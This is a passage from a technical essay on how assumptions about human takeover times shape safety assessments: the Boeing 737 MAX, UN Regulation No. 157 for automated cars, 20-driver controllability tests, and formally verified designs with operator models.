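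The FAA had issued an emergency directive on the problem four months before the Ethiopian crew's flight. The directive described the effects of a false sensor reading and instructed pilots to use the runaway-stabiliser procedure and leave the trim motor off. The crew discussed the cut-out switches and apparently used them, but by then the aircraft was out of trim, and they had to keep pulling on the column to hold it level. Knowing the right action was not enough once the aircraft was in that condition.

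Three flights are too few to show how often crews would fail, especially since two of them are in the record because they crashed. Even the crew that landed safely did not respond as Boeing had assumed. They went through several activations before switching off the motor, and worked through three checklists. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how multiple alerts could affect pilots' responses.

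It recommended that the FAA require Boeing and other makers of large airliners to consider every alert a failure could cause wherever they had assumed that pilots would respond immediately and correctly. It also asked the FAA to develop validated methods for testing such assumptions. A joint study by the FAA and the industry had already reported in 2002 that no method existed for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design.

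### From "immediate" to "realistic"

Boeing's redesign made the aircraft depend less on the pilot. When the FAA allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020, the new MCAS compared both sensors and acted only once each time the angle of attack became too high. It could also now move the stabiliser only as far as a pilot could counteract by pulling on the column.

A month later, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It directed the FAA to require that safety assessments of significant changes to airliners account for "realistic pilot response times". It also required newly certified airliners to have alerting systems that help crews decide what to do first. Congress later exempted the remaining versions of the MAX from the alerting requirement, on condition that Boeing made other safety improvements. In 2024, the FAA replaced its 1988 circular on system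 safety analysis, which was in force when Boeing assessed MCAS.

"Realistic" is a better standard than "immediate", but a manufacturer still has to decide which measurements meet it. In a simulator experiment by Landman and colleagues, airline pilots took an average of 2.0 seconds to make their first control input when they expected a stall and 4.1 seconds when they didn't. Only the slower average represents a pilot who has no reason to expect trouble, but an assessment could use the faster one and still cite real data from qualified pilots.

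### Ten seconds before the car stops itself

The main international rule for cars with Level 3 automation is the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023). It covers systems that keep a car in its lane on roads with a central barrier and no pedestrians or cyclists. It has been in force since January 2021, and the United Nations treaty record listed 57 parties to it. It originally limited these systems to 60 km/h. The current version allows 130 km/h, but only if the car can change lanes while bringing itself to a stop, as Bazilinskyy and colleagues note.

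The regulation calls a takeover request a "transition demand". The car must give one as soon as it detects an unplanned event, such as roadworks or missing lane markings, or a failure that stops it meeting the rules. The request has to include a visual signal and either a sound or a vibration. Within four seconds, it must become more insistent and include a vibration. The car's screens must also stop showing films or games, but this doesn't stop the driver from using a handheld phone.

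If the driver doesn't respond to a takeover request, the car must begin a minimum-risk manoeuvre, which brings it to a stop with its hazard lights on. Except after a severe failure, it must wait at least ten seconds after the request before starting the manoeuvre. A driver who needs 12 seconds can still take over while the car is slowing down, so the ten seconds is not a limit on takeover time.

The paragraphs that set the ten seconds cite no experiment. Published figures suggest ten seconds is generous for most drivers but not all. In the meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues, the mean takeover time was 2.72 seconds across first and later takeovers combined. But in the Volvo track experiment, three of the 16 drivers who received an early request took ten seconds or more to switch off the automation, although they had practised doing so.

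Slow takeovers matter less here than they would in a car that simply gave up control, because the car has to keep driving throughout the ten seconds. In that time, it can travel much farther than the distance its sensors are required to detect.

| Speed | Distance in 10 s | Further distance to stop at 4 m/s² | Minimum range of forward sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 35 m | 46 m |
| 120 km/h | 333 m | 139 m | 130 m |
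| 130 km/h | 361 m | 163 m | 150 m |

The first two distances assume that the car holds its speed until the manoeuvre begins and then brakes at the normal maximum rate. At 120 km/h, a car with the minimum sensor range could reach a newly detected hazard in 3.9 seconds, so it can't rely on the driver to respond. The regulation therefore requires the car to avoid an imminent collision by itself, with full braking if necessary. It bases the minimum sensor ranges on braking at 5 metres per second squared, which would stop a car from 120 km/h in 111 metres.

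The car in the motorway example, which would stop steering seven seconds after its request, would not meet these rules. An approved car would have to continue past the last marking and then, if the driver still hadn't responded, follow a suitable path to a stop without markings. The regulation is stricter for events known in advance, such as a motorway exit, where the car must make the request early enough to stop completely before it gets there.

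### Where approval still depends on the driver

A car that stops in a live lane may still be hit from behind. After a severe failure, the car may begin the stopping manoeuvre immediately but may no longer be able to meet all the requirements. It then has to aim for a safe handover, so the driver's response matters most after these failures, when the automation is least capable. If the car fails to detect a problem, it makes no request and the ten-second period does not start.

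A driver can also take over quickly but badly. During a takeover request, the automation may switch off once the driver is holding the wheel and the car confirms that the driver is attentive, which only requires looking mainly at the road ahead. The students in Berlin who looked at the right readings without taking them in would have passed a test like that. Drivers on public roads were still looking ahead less than usual up to 15 seconds after a request.

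What drivers do after taking over could matter more to a crash estimate than how quickly they take over. Suppose, as an invented example, that a car makes 1,000 takeover requests. Drivers ignore 20 of them, and 1% of the resulting stops lead to a crash. Drivers take over in time for the other 980, but 0.1% of those takeovers lead to a crash because the driver misjudges the situation. The expected number of crashes is 0.2 from ignored requests and 0.98 from timely takeovers, so about 83% of crashes would follow these takeovers. To improve this estimate, the manufacturer would need data on what first-time users do after they take the wheel, since better data on takeover times would do little.

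The regulation also requires the car to check that the driver is available. If the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unfastens the seat belt, the car must make a takeover request. It must also look for signs such as blinking, head movements or use of the controls. If fewer than two kinds of sign have confirmed that the driver is available in the last 30 seconds, the car must treat the driver as unavailable and give a warning. If the warning continues for 15 seconds, the car must make a takeover request.

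A driver who suddenly fell asleep could therefore go 30 seconds before the warning, 15 more before the request and at least another ten before the car began to stop. The car would have to be able to drive itself for at least 55 seconds, or nearly two kilometres at 120 km/h. This sequence is a sensible precaution against the slowest takeovers, since it doesn't require a sleeping driver to wake up and steer, but it can't prevent a silent failure during that time.

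### Twenty out of twenty

Carmakers also need evidence that ordinary drivers can handle a failure. A common test puts 20 drivers in a critical situation, and the system passes if all 20 keep control. The test comes from a code of practice for driver assistance that the European research project RESPONSE 3 published in the 2000s. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in cars, accepts it as evidence of controllability.

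As with the MAX, the result helps determine a category. ISO 26262 rates each hazard partly by whether the share of drivers who could avoid harm is at least 99%, at least 90%, or lower. A better rating usually allows a less rigorous development process.

The strength of the evidence is easy to calculate. If a share *p* of drivers can control the situation and they respond independently, the chance that 20 out of 20 succeed is *p*²⁰. The 95% lower limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

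p = 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.861

Passing the test supports a success rate of about 86%, slightly less than the 90% in the standard, so as many as 14% of drivers might still lose control.

| Success rate to be shown at 95% confidence | People needed if nobody fails |
|---|---|
| 86% | 20 |
| 90% | 29 |
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |

The test is better at catching bad designs than at confirming very good ones. If 28% of drivers would fail, as in the Volvo experiment with silent failures, a system would have about one chance in 700 of passing. A system that 90% of drivers could control would pass 12% of the time. If the manufacturer could repeat the test with 20 new people after a failure, its chance of passing at least once would rise to 23%. An assessor should therefore ask how many times the manufacturer ran the test and what it changed between attempts.

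Recruiting 299 people is expensive, so it is tempting to have each of the 20 take over five times. If nobody fails, the manufacturer has 100 successes, and the same formula seems to give a much better result:

p = 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.970

But the formula requires 100 independent trials. Five takeovers by one person are not independent, because the person learns from each one and brings the same eyesight, habits and understanding to all of them.

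Suppose 14% of drivers would fail their first takeover, but nobody would fail a later one. If 20 people each did five takeovers, the chance of seeing 100 successes would be the chance that all 20 pass the first time, which is 0.86²⁰, or about 5%. The other 80 trials wouldn't change that chance, because everyone would pass them. The success rate would be about 97% over all five takeovers, but 86% for first takeovers.

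In a worse case, the same 14% of drivers would fail every time, perhaps because they can't work the buttons. The chance of 100 successes would again be about 5%, but the true success rate would be 86% for later takeovers as well as first ones. Someone who treated the trials as independent would calculate that chance as less than one in three million and wrongly rule this case out.

| Evidence | Successes | 95% lower limit |
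|---|---|---|
| 20 people, one takeover each | 20 of 20 | 86% |
| 20 people, five takeovers each, wrongly treated as independent | 100 of 100 | 97% |
| First takeovers by the same 20 people | 20 of 20 | 86% |
| First takeovers by 299 people | 299 of 299 | 99% |

Even the 86% applies to first failures only if the participants have not already practised. The RESPONSE 3 code calls for "naive" drivers, who know no more about the system than a future customer would. This excludes the manufacturer's engineers, but volunteers may still expect a failure because they are in an experiment.

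The code specifies 20 valid "data sets" for each scenario. The calculation works only if these come from 20 different people, though an analyst could read the wording as permission to collect several from one person. If experience with one kind of failure might help with another, each person can be tested on only one kind, so testing five kinds requires 100 people.

### The next set of rules

The United Nations has since prepared broader rules for automated driving, which also cover cars that never need a driver. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that more than half of the 62 parties to a 1958 agreement on vehicle approval took part in the vote, and all voted in favor. Thirteen countries, including the United States, Canada and China, approved matching rules under a separate agreement from 1998.

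UN Regulation No. 185, the version for the 1958 agreement, is not yet in force. According to a notification from the United Nations (2026) dated 30 July, it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months. It would then take effect immediately, in late January 2027. Regulation No. 157 remains in use, and *UN R157* (2026), a page on the vehicle-rule tracking website GlobalAutoRegs, lists further amendments for a vote in March 2027.

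Japan's representative explained that the new rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and monitoring of cars in use than on fixed tests with pass marks (meeting report in GlobalAutoRegs, *Information on the amendments introduced*, 2026). This suits systems that are too varied for a single test. But it gives manufacturers more freedom to choose takeover figures, so assessors will have to notice when a figure comes from practised drivers.

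Draft guidance for the new rules may help. According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), the European Commission has proposed that test participants should resemble the system's expected users and not all be engineers, and that manufacturers should be encouraged to show how they calculated the number of participants. On the same day, however, the Commission proposed removing user numbers and statistical methods for choosing a sample size from the guidance on tests of the fallback response (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS guidance and interpretation*, 2026). The removal will matter little if assessors ask for the calculations anyway. But a manufacturer could apparently offer 100 takeovers by 20 ordinary drivers as a calculation, so the guidance would be more useful if the Commission also asked manufacturers to report first takeovers separately.

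In autumn 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed stricter rules for the handover itself (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The car would hand over control gradually and take it back if the driver isn't controlling the car safely. If the driver is not suitably engaged when the time to take over runs out, the car would have to bring itself to a safer state, usually by stopping. These changes would protect first-time users against poor takeovers as well as late ones.

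The same group proposes that an early warning to get ready should not count as the start of the handover. This would also affect how researchers report takeover times. In the five-day commuting study by Large and colleagues, drivers usually received a warning 60 seconds ahead and a request 10 seconds ahead. If a driver took the wheel five seconds after the request, the takeover time would be five seconds measured from the request or 55 seconds measured from the warning.

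Monitoring cars in use could eventually provide the first-failure figures that tests of 20 people can't. Regulation No. 157 already requires each car to record every takeover request and its cause, when and how the driver switched off the automation, and whether the car began a stopping manoeuvre. Manufacturers could use these records to count unanswered requests among new owners. The records would be less useful for measuring takeover times, because they record times only in whole seconds.

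The records may not last long enough, either, because the car overwrites the oldest ones first once its memory is full. A note in the United Nations text mentions a possible capacity of 2,500 entries, or about six months of use. With a memory of that size, if the manufacturer waited until the car's first annual service to download the data, the record of the owner's first takeover would probably be gone.

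## How takeover figures enter formally verified designs

A test with 20 drivers covers only what those drivers did, so some engineers try to prove that a design is safe. In formal verification, they write a mathematical model of the system and a specification, which is a precise statement of what the system must or must never do. They then prove that the model meets the specification in every case the model allows. If the system depends on a person taking over, the model has to include that person, and the proof applies to the real system only if the takeover figures in the model are right.

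### What a proof covers

For the motorway car, an engineer could divide the approach to the roadworks into short time steps and list every state the car can be in, such as "automation steering, request sounding, three seconds left", and which states can follow each one. The specification might be that the car never passes the last lane marking with nobody steering. A program called a model checker then checks every possible sequence of states, and either confirms that none violates the specification or produces one that does. If the transitions between states have probabilities, a probabilistic model checker calculates how likely a violation is.

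The result of the verification depends on the operator model, which is the engineer's description of how the driver behaves. A car with a seven-second time budget passes if the modeled driver always takes the wheel within six seconds of the request, but fails if the driver may take eight. The proof can't show that the operator model is accurate, because the model is one of its premises.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose using proofs like this for advanced AI systems, because they think testing alone can't give enough confidence in their safety. Their approach combines a safety specification, a world model of how the system affects its surroundings, and a verifier that produces a proof or a limit on the probability of harm. The world model has to cover every effect that matters for safety, so it will often have to describe people. Dalrymple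 and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both understandable and highly accurate, so they suggest listing a set of possible behaviours and proving the system safe for all of them. For a takeover, the set might contain every response time from one to ten seconds, with no claim about which is most likely.

Dalrymple and colleagues also show how changes in people's behavior can undermine a safety assessment. If an automated car drives a million miles without its test driver intervening, it probably fails less than once per million miles. But this may stop being true if other drivers get used to automated cars and start driving more aggressively around them. They use the example to show the limits of testing, but the same change would undermine a proof whose world model assumed that drivers were still cautious.

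Proponents of formally verified designs answer objections about inaccurate models by arguing that every approach to safety relies on assumptions, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage because an assessor can find the driver's response time in the model and ask where it came from. But the number alone doesn't show whether it was measured on drivers' first takeover or their ninth.

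*Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, concludes that predictive accuracy alone can't establish that a world model is safe to use. For example, an operator model fitted to repeated takeovers could predict nearly all of them well and still be wrong about first takeovers, because the data contain so few.

### Where the driver's figures came from

*Synthesis for Human-in-the-Loop Control Systems* (Li, Sadigh and colleagues, 2014) presents an algorithm that designs a car's controller and its takeover requests together. The user supplies rules for the car. If no controller can guarantee that the car obeys them whatever the surrounding traffic does, the algorithm works out how the traffic could force a violation. It then times each request to come at least *T* time steps before a state in which failure is unavoidable, while interrupting the driver as little as possible.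 Li and colleagues prove that the car stays safe for the *T* − 1 steps after a request.

*T* is the driver's response time, which the algorithm takes as given. In the published example, one car follows another while a third can block its view, and *T* is one step, with no stated length in seconds. The only measurement Li and colleagues cite is a range of 1 to 2.5 seconds, from a 1982 report on drivers' reactions to events on the road. Even the top of that range is below the 2.72-second mean in the meta-analysis of takeover experiments, which includes many takeovers after a driver's first. The theorem also doesn't cover what the driver does after taking control.

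A larger *T* is safer but may leave no workable design. In the example, traffic can bring the car to a state where failure is unavoidable one step after the start. With *T* set to two, the car would start too close to failure for the theorem to apply. The designer would then need longer-range sensors, slower driving or less demanding rules.

In *Data-Driven Probabilistic Modeling and Verification of Human Driver Behavior*, Sadigh, Driggs-Campbell and colleagues (2014) built a driver model from over an hour of recordings of volunteers driving four simulated courses, sometimes while answering calls or texts. A program sorted the recordings into 150 kinds of situation by the road ahead and the driver's posture, and noted how people steered over the next 1.2 seconds. If 10% of the paths in one situation left the road, the model gave that outcome a probability of 10%. A model checker then calculated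 how likely an attentive or distracted driver was to leave the road during a longer manoeuvre. But the volunteers drove manually, so the data contain no takeovers.

SafeSCAD, a University of York project, addressed a problem closer to Level 3 driving. Calinescu, Alasmari and Gleirscher (2021), in *Maintaining driver attentiveness in shared-control autonomous driving*, designed a controller that sounds alerts or slows the car when the driver's attention drops. Their example has three levels of attentiveness, two alerts and two speeds, which allows 8¹⁶, or about 280 trillion, possible controllers. Their software used a model checker to calculate risk, annoyance and progress over a four-hour drive for each controller it tried, and in under two minutes it found a set with good trade-offs between the three.

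The calculation requires estimates of how quickly drivers become inattentive and how quickly each alert restores their attention. Calinescu and colleagues say these rates are much harder to determine than the timing of the controller's software. They suggest estimating the rates from existing studies, new experiments or cars in use, but note that earlier experiments provide little data on how long drivers take to become inattentive. They had not yet tested the complete system with people.

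SafeSCAD judges the driver's current state with a neural network that predicts how a takeover would go. Pakdamanian, Sheng and colleagues (2020) trained the network in *DeepTake* on data from 17 people aged 18 to 30 in a simple simulator. In about an hour, each person experienced 18 correct takeover requests, 9 hazards with no request and 18 false alarms, so at most 17 of the 765 events, about 2%, could be someone's first. The participants had also done a practice drive, and the experimenters had told them that the car might fail to request a takeover.

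The network was right 96% of the time about whether people would respond, and 93% of the time about whether they would be fast, medium or slow. These people were forewarned and practised, so its accuracy could be lower for a new owner. Calinescu and colleagues consider the accuracy sufficient because their system is for cars that can stop safely without the driver. In such a car, an error would often lead to an unnecessary alert or an avoidable stop, but it would be more serious in a car that can't stop safely on its own.

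In *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems Interacting With Human Operators*, Feng, Wiltsche and colleagues (2015) openly use invented figures for human performance. They model a person operating a drone's camera. In one set of calculations, the operator captures a good image 90% of the time under a low workload and 80% under a high one, until fatigue reduces both rates. Feng and colleagues had no data from real operators, so they chose numbers that follow general trends in human-factors research. This is reasonable for demonstrating a method, but anyone applying it to a real drone would have to replace the numbers.

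### A driver without a history

Many operator models are Markov chains, in which the next state depends only on the current one. *Blending Participatory Design and Artificial Awareness for Trustworthy Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) uses one to describe how people in a user study changed their preferred level of automation. *Correct-by-Construction Advanced Driver Assistance Systems based on a Cognitive Architecture* (2019) starts from a general computer model of human thinking, which engineers can also turn into a Markov chain for a model checker.

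In a simple Markov chain, a driver who is reading when the takeover request sounds has the same chance of responding in time on the first occasion as on the tenth, so the model has no first-failure effect. SafeSCAD's model has a similar limitation. It describes the time until attention changes only by its average, so a driver who has been attentive for an hour is no more likely to lapse in the next minute than one who has just set off.

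The engineer can fix the first problem by adding a yes-or-no entry to each state, recording whether the driver has met this kind of failure before. This at most doubles the number of states, which is seldom a difficulty. The drone models had about 60,000 states, and Feng and colleagues report that their software could handle up to ten billion. But the engineer would then need separate figures for drivers who have met such a failure and drivers who haven't, which researchers rarely report.

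### One proof and two groups of drivers

The following illustration, with invented numbers, shows how much this can matter. A car needs one critical takeover per 1,000 hours, and the time budget is seven seconds. The specification allows at most one late takeover per 100,000 hours. Takeover times follow a lognormal distribution with a standard deviation of 40% of the mean, so the chance of being late is:

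σ² = ln(1 + 0.4²) ≈ 0.148, so σ ≈ 0.385

μ = ln(mean) − σ² ÷ 2

P(late) = 1 − Φ((ln 7 − μ) ÷ σ)

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the logarithm of takeover time, and Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal distribution below *z*. The value of *z* is 2.87 for a mean takeover time of 2.5 seconds and 1.99 for a mean of 3.5 seconds.

| Mean takeover time | Share later than 7 s | Late takeovers | At most one per 100,000 hours? |
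|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 s | 0.2% | One per 480,000 hours | Yes |
| 3.5 s | 2.3% | One per 43,000 hours | No |

The two mean takeover times, 2.5 and 3.5 seconds, differ by one second, the same as the measured difference between first and second takeovers. The extra second makes late takeovers about 11 times as common, even though the car, the specification and the reasoning are the same. A proof based on the 2.5-second mean remains mathematically correct, but it doesn't apply to drivers who average 3.5 seconds.

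A proof with a fixed response time, like that of Li and colleagues, has the same weakness in another form. If the designer sets *T* to the equivalent of seven seconds, the proof treats a later response as impossible, but the lognormal curve has no upper limit. Dalrymple and colleagues offer a rule for such cases. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for *n* steps should hold in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For 100 critical takeovers, this gives about an 80% chance that every driver responds in time if the mean response time is 2.5 seconds, but only about 10% if it is 3.5 seconds.

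### Using only first failures

The most direct remedy is to base the operator model on people experiencing the failure for the first time. In the illustration, the specification holds if no more than 1% of takeovers are late. Showing this with 95% confidence requires testing 299 first-time users and observing no late takeovers.

A good design could easily fail this test by chance. If the true share of late takeovers were 0.2%, the chance of seeing none among 299 people would be only about 54%. A manufacturer could plan to test 628 people for each kind of failure and allow up to two late takeovers. This would provide the same evidence and raise the chance of passing to about 86%.

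The participants would still be forewarned, which could make the result too optimistic. It could also be too pessimistic, because some takeovers in service will not be first takeovers. If about half are first takeovers, as in the earlier five-year calculation, and 2.3% of first takeovers and 0.2% of subsequent ones are late, then about 1.3% of all takeovers are late, and the car in the illustration would still fail.

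### Intervals and the wrong population

An engineer can also replace each single value in the model with a range and check that the specification holds across the whole range. Sadigh and colleagues compared the two approaches in their driver model and found that single values could be too optimistic, while simple ranges might be too cautious. They preferred a more elaborate method that chooses sets of probabilities by how well they fit the data.

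However, their simple ranges are too narrow for what they call a 95% confidence level. A measured probability of 10% becomes a range from 9.5% to 10.5%, no matter how few recordings it comes from. If 10 of 100 recorded paths had left the road, an ordinary 95% confidence interval would run from about 5% to 18%. An event that never occurred in the recordings has a measured probability of zero, and the simple method leaves it there, so a first failure missing from the data could be impossible in the model.

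A proper confidence interval solves this problem but doesn't correct for testing the wrong people. Suppose a manufacturer tests 1,000 drivers who have already practised, and two respond too late. The 95% confidence interval for the share of late takeovers runs from about 0.02% to 0.7%. The specification holds even at 0.7%, so the proof looks robust. But if first-time drivers are late 2.3% of the time, their rate is more than three times the upper limit.

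Testing a larger number of practised drivers would make this worse. With 20 late takeovers among 10,000 people, the interval would shrink to about 0.1% to 0.3% but still be centred on the wrong value. A confidence interval allows for chance in who was sampled, but not for the difference between the people the manufacturer sampled and those who will use the car. To cover it, the engineer needs data on first-time users or an explicit assumption about how much worse they could be. In the illustration, any range that included 2.3% would correctly make the proof fail.

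The same caution applies to systems that calculate ranges while they are running. *Quantitative Predictive Monitoring and Control for Safe Human-Machine Interaction* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that predicts a range of future values and calculates the margin by which each end meets or violates a requirement. In the main example, an insulin pump has to keep a patient's blood glucose above 70 mg/dL. If the prediction is 60 to 80, the margin runs from −10 to +10, and the pump can reduce the dose. The paper also applies the method to semi-autonomous driving in a simulator.

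A car could treat takeovers similarly. If it had a seven-second budget and predicted a takeover time of five to eight seconds, the margin would run from −1 to +2 seconds, and the car could slow down to gain time. But a predictor trained on practised drivers might give three to five seconds for a new owner, and then the car would not slow down.

### Planning for the worst case

The illustration also relies on the lognormal curve, which may underestimate how many people are very slow. An engineer can avoid choosing a curve by using a limit that holds for every distribution with a given mean and standard deviation, known as Cantelli's inequality. For a time budget longer than the mean, it is:

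P(late) ≤ SD² ÷ (SD² + (budget − mean)²)

With a mean of 2.5 seconds and a standard deviation of 1 second, up to 4.7% of drivers could need more than seven seconds, compared with 0.2% under the lognormal curve. The proof would therefore fail even for the practised drivers. The designer could restore it by lengthening the time budget, at least if drivers didn't then take over more slowly.

| Mean and standard deviation | Budget for 1% late, lognormal | Budget for at most 1% late, any distribution |
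|---|---|---|
| 2.5 s and 1.0 s | 5.7 s | 12.4 s |
| 3.5 s and 1.4 s | 8.0 s | 17.4 s |

At 120 km/h, increasing the budget from 5.7 to 12.4 seconds means detecting the roadworks about 415 metres ahead instead of 190. That is a lot of extra distance to require for protection against an unlikely distribution, and the protection still depends on having the right mean and standard deviation. With the 12.4-second budget, the limit for the slower group would be 2.4%, so the proof would no longer guarantee 1%.

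A more radical approach assumes nothing about the operator. Feng and colleagues tried this by modelling the drone's operator as an opponent of the automation who could choose any route at certain points. In the worst case, the operator could send the drone round the same loop forever, so no flight plan could guarantee finishing the mission. To avoid this unrealistic result, they added a probability that the operator leaves the choice to the automation. They expect this probability to be easier to measure than the operator's actual choices, but it makes the proof depend on an estimate of human behaviour again.

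For the motorway car, the worst case is a driver who never responds, so a proof that covers this driver needs a backup. Suppose the specification concerned crashes instead of late takeovers, with the same limit of one per 100,000 hours. If the car stopped itself safely in 99% of cases without a takeover, the crash rate with no driver response at all would be:

1 ÷ 1,000 × 1 ÷ 100 = 1 ÷ 100,000 per hour

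This only just meets the limit. The manufacturer no longer needs to know how quickly people respond to requests, although it would still have to consider drivers who take over promptly and then crash. It also has to show that the stop works 99% of the time, but it can test that thousands of times because repetition doesn't change how the car responds. This remedy requires better sensors and backup steering and brakes, leaves more cars stopped in traffic, and doesn't help with silent failures.

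### Reporting where the proof breaks

The remedy that takes the least work is to report how badly people could perform before the proof fails. For the original specification, the engineer would state that the proof holds only if at least 99% of critical takeovers are on time. With the lognormal curve, this means a mean takeover time of at most about 3.1 seconds. An assessor can compare these values with the evidence on first failures without following the whole proof.

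Sadigh, Sastry and Seshia (2019), in *Verifying Robustness of Human-Aware Autonomous Cars*, studied an automated car that plans its moves using a learned model of what a human driver is trying to achieve. An algorithm searches for the smallest departure from that model that would cause a collision. The smallest departure was 0.11 in one simulated scenario and 0.025 in another, so the car's plan in the second scenario tolerated less than a quarter as much error.

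These limits are in the units the model uses to score driving, which makes them hard to relate to real behaviour. Sadigh, Sastry and Seshia propose estimating the likely error by asking people which of two manoeuvres they prefer, but acknowledge that people may not drive the way they say they prefer. A limit on the share of late takeovers is easier to interpret and to check on the road.

Other assumptions can go unnoticed when only a single limit is reported. If critical takeovers occurred once per 500 hours instead of once per 1,000, at least 99.5% would have to be on time, rather than 99%. The engineer should therefore report how the required success rate changes with the takeover rate. Doing this for several uncertain figures requires repeated calculations but no new participants. It also provides no new evidence about drivers, so an assessor who doesn't know whether first-time users reach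 99% can't accept the proof based on the limit alone.

The limit does give the manufacturer something to monitor after launch. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that AI agents learn models that can be formally analyzed, so that they can detect and correct deviations during use. A fairly small number of cars might be enough to detect a serious error in the takeover figure. A thousand new owners driving 300 hours each would make about 300 critical takeovers in their first year, most of them first ones. If the 0.2% figure were right, the manufacturer would expect fewer than one late takeover. If first-time drivers were late 2.3% of the time, it would expect about six, which would be very hard to explain by chance. However, the manufacturer would detect the error only after the proof had failed for those six drivers.
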